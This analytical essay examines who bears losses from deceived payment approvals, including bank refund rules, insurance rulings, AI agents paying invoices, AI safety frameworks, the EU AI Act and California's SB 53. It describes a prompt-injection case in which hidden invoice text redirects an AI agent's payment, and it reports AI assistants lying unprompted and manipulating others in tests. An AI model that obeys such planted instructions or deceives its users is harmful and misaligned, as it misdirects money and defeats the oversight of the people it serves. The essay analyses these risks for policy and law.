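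Suppose an AI agent had made the same trades after a manager told it to get the most out of the option. There might be no incriminating chat, but the trades would still be evidence. Phillips did not try to get the best price, chose an hour when few people were trading, and stopped as soon as the option paid. An investigator could use the method of Tschantz and colleagues to ask whether any legitimate plan would include those steps. Phillips's expert suggested that he was buying rand to keep his stake in the currency after the option ended. Another expert testified that the trades did not fit that plan, and the jury convicted Phillips.

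Such evidence could show what the agent was trying to do, but not that the manager knew. A strategy the agent found by itself would therefore raise the same problem as variant C.

Fletcher thinks purpose alone is an inadequate test even for human traders. In 2018 regulators lost a case against the trading firm DRW because they relied on intent without proving that its trades had distorted the price. Fletcher would also require harm to the market, either because the trades make prices less accurate or because they are unfair. Trades are more likely to make prices less accurate if one trader dominates the market or few others are trading. They are unfair if a trader creates conditions that improperly reduce other people's chances of success. The harm may be hard to prove, since Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) point out in *Naked Open Market Manipulation and Its Effects* that economists and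 lawyers disagree about whether manipulation by genuine trades is possible even in principle.

Fletcher's test requires harm as well as intent, so it would not by itself cover the agent that acted alone. A US Senate bill from December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have covered such cases under securities law. It would have removed the need to prove scienter when an AI broke that law, and made the people responsible for the AI liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Congress did not pass it.

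A similar rule could work for payments, where the purpose of an approval is easy to state and to check.

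## Who pays when a deceived person approved the payment?

Fraud law gives the victim a claim against the person who lied, but that person has usually disappeared with the money. The loss then falls on the victim, a bank or an insurer. Payment law and insurance law both usually treat a deceived person's consent as real, so victims who get their money back mostly do so through a special refund rule or an extra clause in an insurance policy. These rules and clauses tend to have low limits and narrow definitions, and they are poorly suited to AI agents.

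### The £700,000 instruction

In March 2018, Fiona Philipp and her husband visited a branch of Barclays, where she asked the bank to send £400,000 to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. Three days later, she asked it to send £300,000 to another company there. A caller who claimed to be investigating fraud for the British authorities had convinced the couple that they needed to move their savings to "safe accounts". Barclays phoned her before each payment, and each time she confirmed it. A police officer had already warned the couple about the fraud, but the caller had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police.

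The couple lost most of their life savings. Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must not follow an instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. The Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could have such a duty. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a bank must promptly make a payment that its customer clearly authorizes, and that it is not the bank's job to judge whether the payment is wise.

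Philipp's lawyers also argued that she had never really intended to pay criminals. The court replied that an intention based on a mistaken belief is still real, and quoted an earlier judge: "Fraud does not negative intention." The transaction was voidable, so she could cancel it as against the fraudsters, but not as against the bank, which had deceived nobody.

Barclays's terms allowed it to refuse a payment that it reasonably linked to fraud, but that right did not oblige it to do so. After a tip from the police, it blocked a third payment of £250,000, even though the couple falsely claimed to need the money for an urgent contract. Its earlier phone calls had not helped because the person it was asking already believed the fraudster.

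On this reasoning, a British company whose finance clerk approved a payment to a false bank account would have no claim against its bank either. The clerk was honest and had authority to pay, so the bank had to treat the instruction as the company's own. That is sound contract law, but it leaves the victim with the whole loss. The UK Supreme Court said Parliament and regulators, not judges, should decide whether banks ought to share it.

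### A refund despite consent

Parliament had acted two weeks before the judgment. It required the Payment Systems Regulator to make banks refund some victims of authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the victim into sending the money personally. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the rules, which took effect in October 2024:

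- **Who qualifies.** The rules protect individuals, charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover).
- **Which payments.** The money must move between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers, or CHAPS, the system for large ones.
- **How much.** Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, and may deduct up to £100.
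- **Who bears the cost.** The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half.
- **Exceptions.** A bank can refuse if the customer was not cautious enough, for example in responding to its warnings. It can't use this exception, or make the £100 deduction, if a customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam.

Payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts don't qualify. Ordinary disputes with a seller over goods don't qualify either.

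These rules treat the customer's authorization as valid and still require a refund. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below the cap, so it rarely limits what a victim gets back. But the Philipps would still get nothing today because their money went abroad. A company big enough to have one employee enter bank details and another approve them would probably not qualify either. Reported APP losses on business accounts were £76 million in 2025.

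### Did the refunds reduce fraud?

The regulator hired Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to find out. Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments. It compared the first year under the final rules with the period from April to December 2023, before they were published. It treated the months in between as a transition, because firms may have been preparing for the rules.

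Victims often take months to notice a scam, so simply counting reports would make losses in the most recent period look too low. Frontier therefore dated each scam by its payment date and, for both periods, counted only losses from scams reported within six months. It also used a regression model, a statistical method for separating several influences, to adjust for the peak in losses every summer.

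Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rules took effect. Frontier estimates about 34,800 fewer scams a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent through Faster Payments, so the decline didn't come from people making fewer payments. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported a rise in claims for 2025, but it counts claims when banks close them, and many of the claims concern older scams.

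The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. Its best evidence that the rules caused the decline comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some not at all. This is consistent with the rules having an effect, because the firms with the worst records had the most to lose from the new liability. Part of the pattern would probably appear anyway, because firms that have had an unusually bad period tend to move back toward the average. Interviews provide further evidence that the rules had an effect. One firm that had not joined the earlier voluntary refund scheme said its chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the expected cost of refunds.

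Banks also reimbursed 65% of all APP losses by value, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator gives a figure of 97% for claims within the scope of the policy. Both can be right because the 65% figure includes many losses that the rules exclude. Individual firms reimbursed between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses, although some of that range reflects how they kept their records.

Critics had predicted moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss. Frontier found no evidence of this. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam, though they also said the caution exception was hard to use. However, a survey in January 2025 found that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and people who don't know they are protected have no reason to become careless. The first-year result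 is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how people will behave once the protection is well known.

It is less clear that the rules reduced fraud overall. Consumers' losses to APP fraud through international payments, which the rules exclude, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and fraudsters may have moved there on purpose. Frontier's estimate of the net benefit depends heavily on this:

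| | Millions of pounds a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in APP losses covered by the study | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit from these two** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international losses, if the rules caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit including all four** | **−4 to +8** |

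Frontier still thinks the rules' true net benefit is positive, because APP fraud would probably have grown without them, partly through criminals' use of AI. That is reasonable, though nobody can measure how much fraud would have grown. The firmest finding is that banks put more effort into stopping payments by deceived customers once they had to reimburse the victims.

### The American and European rules

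US federal law protects consumers mainly when someone else moves their money. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act defines an unauthorized transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who quickly reports a stolen card or password usually loses no more than $50.

Under federal rules, who pays depends on whether the fraudster or the customer sends the money. If a fake bank employee talks a customer into revealing a security code and then uses it to make the transfer, it counts as unauthorized under the official commentary on the rules, because the access was obtained by fraud. If the caller instead persuades the customer to press "send", the customer has initiated the transfer and has no federal right to a refund. Banks on the payment network Zelle voluntarily began refunding some victims of impostors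 in 2023.

American businesses fall under a different law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which gives the clerk's employer little help. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a manufacturer lost about $559,000 after following an e-mail with false bank details for its steel supplier. The account belonged to an individual. A federal appeals court held that the credit union receiving the money could rely on the account number alone, because it did not actually know that the name didn't match. In variant D, where the assistant never mentions that the new account is in another company's name, the receiving bank may likewise have no duty to notice the mismatch. In the UK, Confirmation of Payee lets people check the name on an account before they pay.

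European Union negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would require a bank to refund a consumer who approved a payment because a fraudster posed as the bank, provided the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Banks would also be liable if they failed to put proper fraud checks in place. Online platforms that knowingly left up fraudulent content would have to compensate banks for the refunds.

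| What happened | UK | US | EU, under the agreed reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief pays with a consumer's stolen password | Refund | Refund, apart from a small sum if reported quickly | Refund |
| A fraudster persuades a consumer to pay | Refund up to £85,000 if the money stays in the UK | No federal right to a refund | Refund if the fraudster posed as the bank or the bank lacked proper checks |
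| A fraudster deceives a large company's clerk | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none |

The European rule makes the refund depend partly on whom the fraudster imitated. A consumer who obeys an AI clone of a bank employee's voice would have a right to a refund, but one who obeys a clone of a relative's voice would have to show that the bank's checks were inadequate. The distinction makes some sense, since banks can do more to stop fraudsters from imitating them than from imitating a customer's relatives, but the victim is equally deceived in both cases.

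### When an AI agent pays the false invoice

All these rules assume that a person decides to pay. RUSI, the think tank that reported on copycat shops in ChatGPT's answers, imagines a microbusiness that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner has not seen or approved this payment.

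The owner could first argue that the payment was unauthorized. Under UK law, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance instead of approving each payment. The bank will therefore say that the owner consented by giving the agent power to pay invoices. The owner will say that this covered invoices from real suppliers, not payments to someone who hid text in a file. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose who gets paid, and that the rules don't make clear which of these a customer grants by setting up an agent.

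Banks will probably want courts to treat everything the agent's account is able to do as permitted, as computer systems do. An owner who has told the bank in writing that the agent may pay only saved accounts would have a much better case than one who connected the agent without telling the bank about any limits.

The business could also try to claim an APP refund. It is small enough to qualify, and the money went to someone it never meant to pay. But the rules describe a fraudster who uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated software. Britain's *Fraud Act 2006* explicitly covers lies told to machines, but the refund rules don't specify how their definition applies to such lies.

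The owner can reasonably argue that deceiving a person's tool to take their money is deceiving that person. Even if that argument succeeds, the caution exception would be awkward to apply. If the bank displays a warning that the account name doesn't match and the agent dismisses it, the bank could say that the customer ignored the warning, even though no person read it.

RUSI concludes that such a payment may fall outside both sets of protections because it is too "authorised" for one and not human enough for the other. Extending the APP refund to it seems the better solution, because the victim has lost the money in the same way and banks would have the same reason to look for suspicious accounts. But the two banks would split the bill, while the agent's developer, who may be best placed to make the agent resist hidden instructions, would pay nothing. Some of Frontier's interviewees made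 a similar complaint about online platforms and phone companies, where many scams begin. Banks that had to cover losses caused by other companies' software might also refuse to deal with it. According to RUSI, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers in October 2026 about "rogue agents" and urged them to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

Neither route would help in variant C, where the clerk authorizes the payment and the money goes to the wrong place, but no one has run a scam.

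### Would a bank have to question a machine?

After *Philipp*, banks still have one duty to delay payment, called the Quincecare duty after an earlier case. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent, such as a company director, is trying to defraud the customer, it must not pay until it has checked that the customer authorized the instruction. The duty exists because customers don't give agents authority to defraud them, so a dishonest agent's instruction may not be the customer's.

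Whether that duty extends to AI agents is an open question. An AI is not an agent in the legal sense, so a court might see the payment as an instruction that the customer gave by using a tool, and under *Philipp* the bank would then have to carry it out. The AI in RUSI's example has also been fooled and isn't trying to defraud its owner, so it is more like Fiona Philipp than a thieving director.

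The bank's duty, however, depends on whether the agent had authority, and an agent can lack authority without being dishonest. If the owner allowed payments only to saved accounts, a payment to a new account falls outside that permission, whatever caused it. Under ordinary agency law, the bank could still rely on the appearance of authority unless it had reason for doubt and failed to make reasonable inquiries.

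The owner might get more help from an Australian test that the Supreme Court discussed without deciding the point. Under that test, a bank should not make a payment if a reasonable banker would realize that the customer would not want it made if they knew what the bank knows. The test could not have helped Philipp, because she already knew the amounts, the destination and the names of the companies. But the owner of an AI agent may know none of this, while the bank can see that the receiving account is new and perhaps that other customers have complained about it.

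Even then, the duty would cover few payments. *Tacking fraud* (Bergson, 2026) argues that a bank has no general duty to investigate and must act only when something it knows calls for an explanation. Bergson represented Barclays in *Philipp*, but the Court of Appeal has since taken the same view of agents' authority, in *Giwa v JNFX* (2025). A single £900 invoice would hardly arouse suspicion, but an agent paying forty new accounts overnight might. So might a police warning that criminals had found a way to control that product.

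The bank would also have to ask the right party. If it sent its question to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent might confirm the payment, and the check would fail as the phone calls to Philipp did. Linklaters' *High Court continues to grapple with the scope of the Quincecare duty* describes two cases from 2025 in which parties used new arguments to test the limits of *Philipp*, so a case about an AI agent may come soon.

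### Is a tricked employee's transfer "computer fraud"?

A company that can't recover the money from its bank may turn to its insurer. Many businesses buy crime insurance that covers "computer fraud". US courts have disagreed about whether that includes a payment an employee sends because of a false e-mail, partly because the policies are worded differently.

In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a caller asked Apache, an oil company, to change a supplier's bank details. An employee said the request had to come on the supplier's letterhead. The fraudsters then e-mailed a forged letter from a look-alike address. Another employee phoned the number on the letter, reached the fraudsters and approved the change. Apache lost about $2.4 million after recoveries. Its insurance policy covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The Fifth Circuit,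 a federal appeals court, held that the insurer did not have to pay because the e-mail was "merely incidental" to a transfer that Apache had authorized. Since almost every modern fraud involves an e-mail, the court feared that a broader reading would turn computer-fraud insurance into insurance against fraud in general.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result on nearly identical policy wording in *Ernst and Haas v. Hiscox* (2022). An employee of a property-management company had paid false invoices because of emails that seemed to come from a superior. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022), the insurer treated the unwitting employee as an intervening actor, so that the fraud was not the direct cause of the loss. The court held that the fraud had directly caused the loss. It also faulted the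 trial court for limiting coverage to unauthorized computer use such as hacking, according to Troutman Pepper (2022). A federal court in Alaska soon drew on the decision when it ruled for a city that had paid someone posing as a supplier.

The facts differ somewhat, since Apache's staff made inquiries between the first e-mail and the payment, while the employee in *Ernst and Haas* followed instructions. But the courts mainly disagree about whether a deceived person's decision breaks the link between the lie and the loss. The Ninth Circuit's answer is more convincing, because the purpose of the e-mail was to get the employee to make that decision. The Fifth Circuit's reading also has the odd result that a company that tried to check the request is no better off, and perhaps worse off, than one that paid at once.

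In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), Medidata won because of the technical wording of its insurance policy. Fraudsters had inserted code into e-mails so that Medidata's mail system displayed the name and picture of its president, and an employee sent them about $4.8 million. The policy required a fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system or a "change to Data elements". The Second Circuit found that the forged e-mails met that test and that the employee's part in the transfer did not break the causal link between the fraud and the loss. This reasoning would help less with AI impersonation by phone, because a cloned voice changes no data in the victim's computers, even though it may be far more convincing than a forged e-mail header.

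Other policies refer to consent directly. In *Mississippi Silicon v. AXIS* (2021), a manufacturer had sent just over $1 million to a false supplier. Its insurance for computer transfer fraud covered only transfers made "without the Insured Entity's knowledge or consent". The company argued that its knowledge and consent didn't count because it had not known the true facts. The Fifth Circuit replied that employees had known about the transfers and approved them, which is almost exactly the Supreme Court's answer to Philipp.

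By then, insurers had begun to sell separate cover for deception, often called "social engineering fraud" and with a much lower limit. In *SJ Computers v. Travelers* (2022), a fraudster sent false supplier invoices to a purchasing manager. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* notes that the fraudster then hacked the manager's e-mail account. The company's chief executive paid nearly $600,000. The policy offered $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering fraud. The computer fraud coverage applied only to an "intentional, unauthorized, and fraudulent" entry of data and excluded entries that employees made because of a false instruction, so a Minnesota judge limited the company to $100,000.

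| Case | Words that decided it | Did computer-fraud cover apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Apache* (2016) | "resulting directly from the use of any computer" | No |
| *Medidata* (2018) | "entry of Data into", "change to Data elements" | Yes |
| *Mississippi Silicon* (2021) | "without the Insured Entity's knowledge or consent" | No |
| *Ernst and Haas* (2022) | "resulting directly from the use of any computer" | Yes |
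| *SJ Computers* (2022) | "intentional, unauthorized, and fraudulent" | No |

### The 2026 rulings

Recent decisions suggest that insurers have largely settled the question by rewriting their policies. The facts of the Fifth Circuit's *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026) closely resemble the clerk's case. Blue Compass was having a sales center built. In February 2022 it received an e-mail, supposedly from its builder, with new bank details. It updated the builder's record and then paid an ordinary progress invoice for $1,251,068.34 to the fraudster.

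Blue Compass's policy covered "Deception Fraud" up to $100,000, and computer and funds-transfer fraud up to $2 million. The $2 million coverage excluded any loss resulting from Deception Fraud, and the insurer paid $100,000. Blue Compass argued that Deception Fraud required someone posing as a vendor, and that its builder was not a vendor because it was selling a building instead of services. The court rejected this argument in June, leaving Blue Compass with more than $1.1 million of the loss.

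Deception can defeat an insurance claim even when there was also a breach. Hackers took over the e-mail account of the chief financial officer at an Illinois office that manages insolvent insurance companies. They told employees to send out about $7 million, of which the office recovered $3 million. Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered* quotes an exclusion for money sent "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction" that arrived by e-mail. The Seventh Circuit applied the exclusion because the employees had followed such an instruction, even though it came from a real company account. Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope of Coverage for Losses* (2025) reports that the trial court let the office's claim against a second insurer continue.

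Insurance against deception does not always pay out, because the policy's definitions can be very specific. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Insurer Beats Law Firm on Coverage for Imposter Email Scam* (2026) reports on a Mississippi law firm that transferred money for a client who turned out to be using a false identity. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Court insured not covered for social engineering attack despite endorsement* (2026), the insurer said its policy covered only impostors who posed as someone already doing business with the firm. The fraudster had posed as a new client, so the firm got nothing. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Cyber fraud insurance coverage gaps* describes courts as increasingly unwilling to extend crime policies to deception unless the wording clearly provides for it.

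### Misleading "a person"

The Blue Compass policy defines Deception Fraud as "the intentional misleading of a person" by someone pretending to be, for example, a vendor. If an AI agent handled the company's bank details, a fraudster who fooled only the agent would arguably not have misled a person. The $100,000 cover would then not apply, but neither would the exclusion that blocked the $2 million cover. Depending on the wording of that larger cover, the company might recover twenty times as much as it would if an employee had been fooled, or it might recover nothing.

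The insurer could answer that the fraudster misled the company's staff through the agent, since the staff believed the payments were genuine. No ruling described here settles this. Given how insurers responded to the earlier cases, they will probably not leave the question to the courts for long, so a business that lets an agent make payments has reason to check whether its policy covers payments made by a deceived agent.

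An assistant's own lie fits these policies even less well. In variant C, the assistant does not pretend to be the supplier and nobody is trying to steal anything, so crime insurance would probably not cover the loss. The company's best hope is that the money went to another of its suppliers, whose account number the colleague had copied by mistake. That supplier is easy to find and would normally have to return the money.

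## Do AI safety frameworks and AI laws cover it?

Banks and insurers deal with a misdirected payment after the money has gone. AI developers and regulators could act earlier, by testing a model before release or banning certain uses. Several of their rules mention manipulation, but most apply only to harm on a very large scale, and almost none cover a case where a clerk approves one false bank account.

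### What the developers promise

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind has gone furthest on manipulation. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means beyond what would be expected in a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

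A model that gets close to the level crosses an alert threshold, which prompts staff to assess the risk and plan a response. If the model reaches the level, the company has to build safeguards (such as monitoring and user verification), test them, and write a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can still release the model, but an internal governance body must accept the safety case before most outside releases.

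The reviewers may also consider other companies' models. If an equally capable model is already public with weak safeguards, they can conclude that releasing their own adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

Google DeepMind also recommends protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend costlier security, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and society can defend itself. Protecting the weights would not help the clerk, since the fraudster in variant A can use the model through an ordinary account.

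The framework has two larger gaps. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, in weapons and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), but not in manipulation. A model that helped criminals steal a few million dollars might therefore not reach any level. The second gap is that the manipulation level covers only misuse by people. Variant C, where the assistant lies unprompted, belongs under misalignment, but the tracked level there applies to models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to significantly undermine human control, which is much more than a model needs to lie about a phone check.

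Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) reported that the model had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behavior in one-on-one conversations, but too little to reach the alert threshold for manipulation. It did cross the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for weapons, so the company evidently considers manipulation the more distant danger. The company also acknowledges that its tests may understate what the model can do and that bad actors could use it on a large scale. The model card gives no figure for the manipulation threshold, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how close the model is to reaching it.

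Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes independent testing for manipulation. But its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections only on cyberattacks and weapons, so the company appears to put more work into measuring manipulation than into checking its defenses against it.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its framework. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories and graded each from "low" to "critical". Critical persuasion meant content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "medium". Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

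OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Of these, the investigations seem most likely to catch someone who deceives finance clerks, though usually after the first victims have paid.

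Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Zvi objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Zvi had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework and noted that it was not even among the "research categories", which OpenAI uses for risks it is still learning to measure. Zvi also rejected the general approach of defending only against threats that somebody can describe in detail.

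OpenAI doesn't appear to have restored the persuasion category since. It still uses the framework for other risks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model. Under the current framework, no result on persuasion could lead to a similar announcement.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, saying the capability was too poorly understood to include. The rewritten version from February 2026 also concentrates on weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research. Anthropic treats manipulation mainly as a question of how the model itself behaves. Its sabotage report (Anthropic, 2025), for example, assesses the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.

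Its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, take the same approach. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the model was more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive other participants in a simulation when told to pursue one narrow goal at all costs. This behavior is close to variant B, and a framework that tests only for misuse by criminals could miss it. Unlike crossing a threshold, reporting such a result doesn't oblige Anthropic to take any particular action.

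### The European ban, condition by condition

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets its three conditions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

**Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. An invented phone check is deceptive in the ordinary sense, but it's unclear whose purpose counts if nobody wanted the lie. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can qualify even if no person intended it to manipulate, for example because it picked up manipulative habits in training. That reading could cover variant C, though the guidelines don't bind courts. Variant D is harder to cover because, although leaving out the account holder's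 name misleads the clerk, a company could argue that an incomplete summary is a poor answer and not a "technique".

**Distorted behavior.** The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. Because the effect is enough, victims don't have to prove an aim. Causation is harder to prove. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, a chatbot's promotion raised the share of people choosing the worse fund from 36% to 66%. If the chatbot pushed nobody toward the better fund, about 45% of those who chose the worse fund did so because of it (30 ÷ 66), but nobody can tell which ones. A regulator could use such figures to show that a product distorts decisions in general, but a single clerk's case would be harder to prove, unless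 the lie was about something as decisive as a phone check.

The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, **significant harm** to that person, another person or a group. The Act's recitals mention financial interests and harm that accumulates over time. Whether one misdirected invoice causes significant harm may depend on the size of the company that loses the money. It is not certain that a company counts as a "person" here, but it probably does, because neighboring bans refer specifically to a "natural person" (a human being) and this one does not.

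The ban therefore covers more of ordinary business than any developer's framework does. It would fit the case of a bank whose chatbot steers thousands of customers into bad funds. It does little about variant A, where the fraudster is already committing a crime and is unlikely to fear an administrative fine. It has an odd result in variant B, because the employer that set the cost target is both the user of the system and the victim.

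### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers that follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce it and assess the model again. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before releasing it.

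OpenAI signed the code, so it has promised European regulators to assess the risk of manipulation, which it removed from its own framework. This makes the removal less important than it looked in April 2025. But a company making this assessment still has a lot of freedom to decide how much manipulation is acceptable.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or at "high-stakes decision-makers". The second group could include some approvers, arguably the chairman of Fideuram but probably not a clerk who approves supplier accounts. The code applies only to general-purpose models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. A firm that turns such a model into an invoice assistant has no duty under the code to test whether the assistant misleads clerks.

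### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's law on advanced AI comes closest to naming this kind of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The law makes large developers publish safety frameworks, requires reports of critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

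Those duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk" in *California SB 53* (2025). The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
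- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute specifies that theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means lying to an owner who then willingly hands over the property. This is very close to what happens to the clerk. Many fraud claims fail because nobody can find a human who knew about the lie, but the statute doesn't require one. A court would ask whether a human in the AI's place would have committed the crime.

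The condition about oversight is harder to apply. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone was supervising the AI than to count the clerk's approval as human oversight, as a developer could argue. Theft by false pretense always involves an owner who agreed to hand something over, so if the victim's consent counted as oversight, the statute's reference to that crime would have almost no use. A fraudster who directs the assistant message by message is supervising it, so the definition excludes the most common kind of AI fraud, however large the loss. Supervision might be absent if the fraudster sets an agent to defraud a thousand companies and doesn't check on it again.

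Variant C would probably fail for another reason. Theft by false pretense requires an intent to obtain someone's property, for oneself or someone else, by deceiving them. An employee who invents a phone check to clear a queue, believing the new account is correct, is dishonest but lacks that intent. An AI that did the same would not have committed the imagined crime. Its lie might instead count as evading its user's control, which is listed separately.

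The $1 billion threshold excludes nearly everything on record. A single incident would have to be more than nine times as large as the Fideuram fraud to exceed it. Losses from business email compromise exceed it every year, but they are the total of many separate crimes.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law also has exceptions, including one for information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. This exception would rarely matter in a case of persuasion, since a message written for one clerk about one supplier isn't public information.

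### What has to be reported

Reporting duties could reveal harm too small to meet these thresholds, but under both systems an event counts as an incident only if its results are serious. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code sets a deadline for each kind of incident.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline for a first report |
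|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control, or tampering with or theft of the model's weights, that causes death or injury | 15 days |
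| SB 53 | The model deceives its own developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, a very large misdirected payment might count as serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether that includes purely financial losses. The AI Act has separate incident rules for "high-risk" systems, but an invoice assistant is not on its list of high-risk uses.

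The best-documented case of unprompted deception, from the British test of July 2026, would probably not have been reportable under California's or the EU's law. California's law covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer, and the agent in that test lied to a stranger. The EU definitions require serious harm or a serious breach, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The case became public because AISI chose to publish it.

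### The four variants under each rule

The table applies these rules to the clerk's case, assuming the company loses the price of one ordinary invoice.

| Rule | A: fraudster uses the AI | B: deployer sets a target | C: AI lies unprompted | D: only true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Below the harm threshold | Below the harm threshold | Not misuse by a person | Below the harm threshold |
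| OpenAI's tracked categories | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Banned if the loss is significant | Possibly banned, but the user is also the victim | Possibly banned, if the system's own purpose counts | Perhaps no manipulative technique |
| EU code | Developer assesses the general risk, not this use | Same | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | Below the harm threshold, and a human directs the AI | Below the harm threshold, and probably no theft | Below the harm threshold, and probably no theft | Below the harm threshold |
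| Required incident reports | No reportable event | No reportable event | No reportable event | No reportable event |

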